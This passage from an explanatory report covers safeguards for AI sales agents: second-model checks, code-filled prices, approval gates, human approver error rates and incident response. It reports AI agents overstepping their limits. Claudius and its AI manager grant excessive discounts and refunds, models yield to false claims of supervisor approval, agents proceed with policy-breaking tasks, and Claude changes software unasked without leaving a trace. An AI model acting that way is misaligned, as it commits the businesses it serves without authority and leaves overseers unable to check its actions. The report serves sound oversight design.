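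A bigger gap for sales is that the second model checked only attempts to change something, such as a booking. Kang and colleagues point out that it would miss an agent that promised a refund in words without issuing one. Most unauthorised promises in sales emails are likewise made only in words. A company could run the check on every outgoing message, at a higher cost, but the experiment didn't test this.

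Klein (2026), in *How do you prevent hallucinations and off-brand messages?*, argues against using a model as the second check. Klein, a consultant who builds and teaches these systems, reasons that an argument that works on the first model will also work on the second. A later phase of the Claudius shop experiment, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), offers some support. In that phase, Claudius got an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, tripled refunds and doubled store credits.

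Kang and colleagues' second model was also the same as the first, yet it helped. The most likely explanation is that its only task was to apply a checklist, whereas Seymour had revenue targets. Klein's worry about persuasion is still partly right. Even with the second model, the number of forbidden requests that GPT-5.4 refused every time fell from 24 to 21 when simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request. Customers can't persuade ordinary code, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a program that always gives the same answer can be wrong every time.

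### Looking up prices and places

Klein's rule is to use code wherever a task has a known correct answer. Prices, terms and earlier quotes should be in the CRM, so a program can fetch them. In Klein's system, an agent drafts the offer from the CRM, and Klein sets the price and sends it.

In a stricter design, the model writes a placeholder, such as "[ticket price]", instead of a price, and ordinary code replaces it with the current figure. The code also holds back any draft in which the model has typed an amount or percentage itself. Commitments without figures, such as "Half price", "we'll match their quote" and "Agreed", would still get through.

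Anthropic found that one of its most useful changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic upgraded the model and its tools at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much this change contributed. The checks also depended on a prompt, which Claudius could have ignored.

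Availability is harder to handle than price, because two agents can see "one place left" before either sends its email. The software has to check for a place and reserve it in a single step, with a name and an expiry date on the reservation. If the warehouse-scanner company had done this, its agent could not have offered the same panel place to three sponsors.

A filter that reads only the wording of an email can't replace this check, because "The last panel place is yours" looks the same whether the place is free or not. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested this problem with 120 office tasks. Completing half of them would break a company policy for a reason the agent couldn't see, such as a restricted personnel document in a folder for new employees. Five models went ahead in at least 54 of those 60 cases. A content-only filter judged 69 per cent of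 cases correctly, against 93 per cent for a check with access to the company's records. Wu and Gong designed both the tasks and the better check, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday work.

The check must also not rely on the model's own claims. The rules in *NOMOS* (2026) use only the results of real database look-ups and what the user has written. A draft that mentions the events team's approval would therefore fail unless the database contained that approval. Rules for sales would need to be stricter, because the user is a buyer who may claim that a manager has already agreed.

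### Limiting what the agent can send

Workday's *8 Sharp Wake Up Calls Reveal Why Lawless AI Fails* relays its technology chief's advice to give an agent only the permissions its work requires. For an AI SDR, that might mean one mailbox and no access to the public agenda. Salesforce's *Autonomous agents to scale your sales team* (2025) tells customers to give the agent an email address that nobody else uses. The agent's messages are then easier to find later, and the company can shut off the address without cutting off an employee.

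Salesforce also lets customers cap the number of replies the agent may send to one lead, which helps against buyers who keep asking. If an agent gives in to one request in 50, a buyer has about a 10 per cent chance of success with five replies and about 45 per cent with 30.

In the 2025 version, follow-up emails appear in the lead's history a day before they go out, so a salesperson can still edit them. Replies to a prospect's questions go out without that delay, although an agent is more likely to promise something in a reply.

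### How SaaStr restricts Hexi

SaaStr's agent Hexi, which emails neglected leads, combines several of these safeguards. The only detailed account of it comes from Salesforce, which sells the software and whose engineers helped build the agent. The build took three weeks, and SaaStr uploaded the first 1,250 leads by hand. Hexi writes each email using the lead's CRM record, past event attendance, email activity and website visits. It schedules follow-ups by time zone and passes valuable leads to a salesperson.

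Hexi's instructions forbid it to schedule meetings itself, exceed SaaStr's discount limit or promise anyone a speaking slot. If a prospect raises one of these subjects, the instructions guide the model's response. Fixed workflows, which Salesforce calls Flows, handle the escalation, so it doesn't depend on the model deciding to escalate. Lerutte then gets a Slack alert with the prospect's details, what they have responded to and why Hexi flagged them. She can review the case and reply from there.

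All three bans are part of the model's prompt, so they work only if the model follows them. Once the workflow has started, it doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but Salesforce doesn't explain what starts it. A program that searches for the word "speaking" would miss "Could our chief executive do a session?" If the model sorts the emails first, one sorting error could prevent the alert. Salesforce also doesn't say whether Hexi's reply waits for Lerutte. If the reply doesn't wait, she may learn of a promise only after the prospect has received it.

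SaaStr could enforce two of the bans without relying on the model, by withholding calendar access and having the software reject discount codes above the limit. Hexi could still offer a meeting or a larger discount in words. Software limits like these can't enforce the ban on speaking slots, because Hexi can promise a slot without using any other system.

In May 2026 SaaStr replaced the manual upload, so every event signup now goes straight to Hexi. This saves work but removes the step at which someone could have left out a company in a dispute with SaaStr. Salesforce credits Hexi with $2.7 million in sales but publishes no count of broken rules or missed alerts. Its account is therefore better evidence of how such an agent is built than of how well the bans work.

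### A rule set for a conference

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. It sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The warehouse-scanner company could use a similar gate for its yearly conference:

| Route | Messages | What the software does |
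|---|---|---|
| Goes out freely | Travel directions, a link to the speaker application form, a question about a sponsor's goals | Sends the email and logs it |
| Needs a database check | Ticket and package prices, package contents, the standard 10 per cent code, free booths, meeting times | Inserts the current value, reserves anything scarce, and holds the email if the record is missing or out of date |
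| Needs a person | Panel places, lower prices, exclusive deals, joint marketing, guest articles, refunds, changes to a signed order, acceptance of a buyer's terms, anything not listed above | Holds the draft, sends a standard acknowledgement and alerts someone who can approve it |

Unlisted messages go to a person because no list of forbidden promises can be complete. Spending limits can keep that person's queue short. Salesforce's presentation gives the example of a shop's agent that may refund up to $100 without approval.

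Suppose the logistics firm writes, "We'll sponsor for $20,000 if our chief executive can join Thursday's panel." The model drafts "Agreed, see you both on Thursday!" A word filter would pass the draft because it mentions neither a price nor a panel, so the software has to compare it with the buyer's email. When the software finds the condition there, it holds the draft and sends a fixed text instead: "Our programme team chooses all speakers. Anna will reply by Wednesday." That text is also a commitment, so somebody has to make sure Anna replies.

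Anna sees the buyer's condition, the draft, the rule that stopped it and the names of any other sponsors who want the place. If the programme team agrees, the software records the place with the approver's name before it sends the confirmation.

Recognising that "Agreed" accepts a condition takes some understanding of language, so the company would probably use a model for the sorting. The rule set would therefore still depend on a model, but one that isn't used for selling.

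### Whether people catch bad promises

An approval step works only if the approver rejects the actions they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software jobs supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40 per cent of the actions that went too far. An unrequested call to the airport got through 88 per cent of the time, probably because it seemed helpful, and a public post about the trip 21 per cent of the time.

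Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. Still, choosing "ask" mostly postponed the decision. If the scanner company never sells places on its main stage, it should set that rule to "never" rather than leave the decision to whoever is on duty.

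Yan's participants had nothing at stake, but in a real company a salesperson with a quota has a reason to approve a generous promise. The person who must keep the promise, such as the events manager who has to find the panel place, is usually a better approver because they have a reason to refuse.

Approvers also catch more bad requests when they see the relevant limits and history. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's limits. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55 per cent of the bad requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Those who saw the original limits, the relevant history and a sentence explaining the combined effect approved 24 per cent and took 33 seconds. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests,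 86 per cent against 92. Volunteers given a plain list of events approved 33 per cent of the bad requests, so most of the improvement came from having the information at all.

Real approvers may do worse, because nearly everything in their queue will be harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software workers, finds that people who keep clicking "approve" may be tired or in a hurry, and may not trust the agent. Some users give up on approval entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files, 80 of which involved actions that users had approved automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

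### Random review and filtered review

At the assumed rate of one unauthorised promise in 10,000 emails, SaaStr's agents would send seven among their 70,000 emails each month. An employee who reads a random 2 per cent of those emails, or 1,400, has only about a 13 per cent chance of finding at least one of the seven (1 minus 0.98 to the seventh power). To have a 90 per cent chance, the employee would need to read about 19,600 emails, which would take more than 160 hours at thirty seconds each.

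Now suppose that a filter flags 3 per cent of the emails and that these include 90 per cent of the unauthorised promises. The employee would read 2,100 emails in about 18 hours, and these would contain about six of the seven promises on average. There is still a roughly even chance that the filter would miss at least one.

The employee may read a bad promise and still miss it. They will catch about five bad promises if they wrongly approve 24 per cent of them, as Hossain and colleagues' best-informed volunteers did, and about three if they wrongly approve 55 per cent. Only one flagged email in about 330 would contain a real problem, so the employee's attention may well drift.

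A company can test its filter by writing 100 varied promises, mixing them into ordinary emails and counting how many the filter flags. The promises should include replies such as "Agreed" and "that should be fine", as well as obvious offers of a discount.

Random review is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If 1 per cent of emails contained a wrong date, a sample of 1,400 would include about 14 such emails. SaaStr, for example, reports finding old event dates and a lower-case spelling of the company's name when reading its agents' output. A quick daily skim can find mistakes like these and still miss a rare promise of a speaking slot.

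### Whether supervision cancels the savings

One objection to approval steps is that a company saves nothing if people spend all day checking the agents. SaaStr seems to be an example. In summer 2025, Lemkin and Lerutte together spent about 30 minutes a day on three agents. A year later, with more than 20 agents, they reported spending eight hours a day each.

Most of that time apparently didn't go on approvals. On the Tuesday that SaaStr describes, Lerutte spent about an hour checking revenue, campaigns and automations. She began the other seven hours with a small job, redirecting some old web forms. The agent said one of the pages wasn't very good, and she ended up rebuilding the pages with it. This is one person's day, but it suggests the agents mainly created new projects.

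Supervision takes the most time at the start. SaaStr's *How to Make Sure Your AI SDR Is Actually Any Good* recommends 15 to 20 hours of training a week. SaaStr's *10x Times Zero Is Still Zero* reports that staff read the first 1,000 emails, scored each out of five and marked anything below four for retraining. They trained the agent daily for 30 days, checked its work daily for another 90, and now spend 30 to 45 minutes a day on it. Checking takes this little time partly because staff check only a small share of the emails. At thirty seconds each, 45 minutes is enough for 90 of the roughly 2,300 emails that SaaStr's agents send on an average day.

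The usual reply to the objection is that only messages containing promises need approval. This works well for cold email. Assuming an employee needs four minutes to write an email, SaaStr's staff spent about 470 hours a month writing their old total of 7,000. Approving all 70,000 of the agents' emails would take longer, about 640 hours, at 33 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' best-informed volunteers. Approving only the 2,100 flagged emails would take about 19 hours, and a less precise filter that flagged 10 per cent would raise that to about 64.

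The reply is weaker for negotiations, where almost every message contains a price or a benefit, so the agent saves little more than the time it takes to write a draft. Website chat has a different problem, because a visitor who asks for a discount at 2 a.m. won't wait until staff are back at work. A company can have the agent take the question and promise an answer in the morning, but it will lose some of the quick sales it bought the agent to win.

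### After the promise has gone out

When someone discovers an unauthorised promise, the company should first stop the agent from sending more of them, including any queued follow-ups. Then it needs to find every similar message, because the same question or document tends to produce the same error each time.

Searching for a promise's original wording will miss some repeats of it, because the agent may have written "a place on the panel" to one sponsor and "see you on stage" to another. Searching by cause works better, for example by listing every email the agent sent after someone uploaded last year's brochure. This requires a record of what the model received as well as what it wrote. SaaStr learned this after Claude changed its software without being asked and left no trace, and it now advises companies to log their agents' decisions as well as their outputs. The conversation log in Salesforce's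 product is off until an administrator turns it on, so it won't help trace a mistake made before then.

The company should contact recipients the same day if it can, before they book flights or turn down a competitor. Speed can also matter legally, because a seller can usually withdraw an ordinary offer until the buyer accepts it. A named person should explain which promise was wrong and what happens next. If the company hasn't yet decided whether to keep the promise, it can at least write, "Please don't book any travel until I've confirmed this."

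Whether to honour the promise depends on what it would cost, whether the company can keep it, and what the recipient has already done because of it. If the scanner company's agent offered 20 per cent off a $20,000 sponsorship when the limit was 10 per cent, honouring the offer would cost an extra $2,000 per sponsor. For three sponsors, the total would be $6,000, which is probably less than it would cost to dispute the offers. If the agent made the offer to 200 companies, the cost could reach $400,000, so the scanner company might honour it for those that had accepted and withdraw it from the rest. It should treat companies in the same position alike, because sponsors talk to each other. Anyone who has accepted or paid may have a legal claim, so a lawyer should look at those cases first.

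The scanner company should deal first with the logistics firm, one of the three sponsors offered the single panel place. If the programme team refuses, the scanner company should offer to refund the sponsorship and pay for the flight. It could suggest a workshop instead, but should first ask whoever runs the workshops, to avoid making another unauthorised promise. The battery maker needs to hear before Friday, when it expects to decide. The software supplier has lost little but deserves to know that the place has gone.

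Finally, someone has to correct the CRM, including every field, agenda and scheduled email that drew on the original error. The promise will remain in the email history, where the agent may read it and build on it. A field marked "offer withdrawn" makes this less likely if the software always includes it in the model's input. The company should also add the bad email to its tests, along with some ordinary emails to check that the new rule doesn't stop the agent from answering harmless questions.
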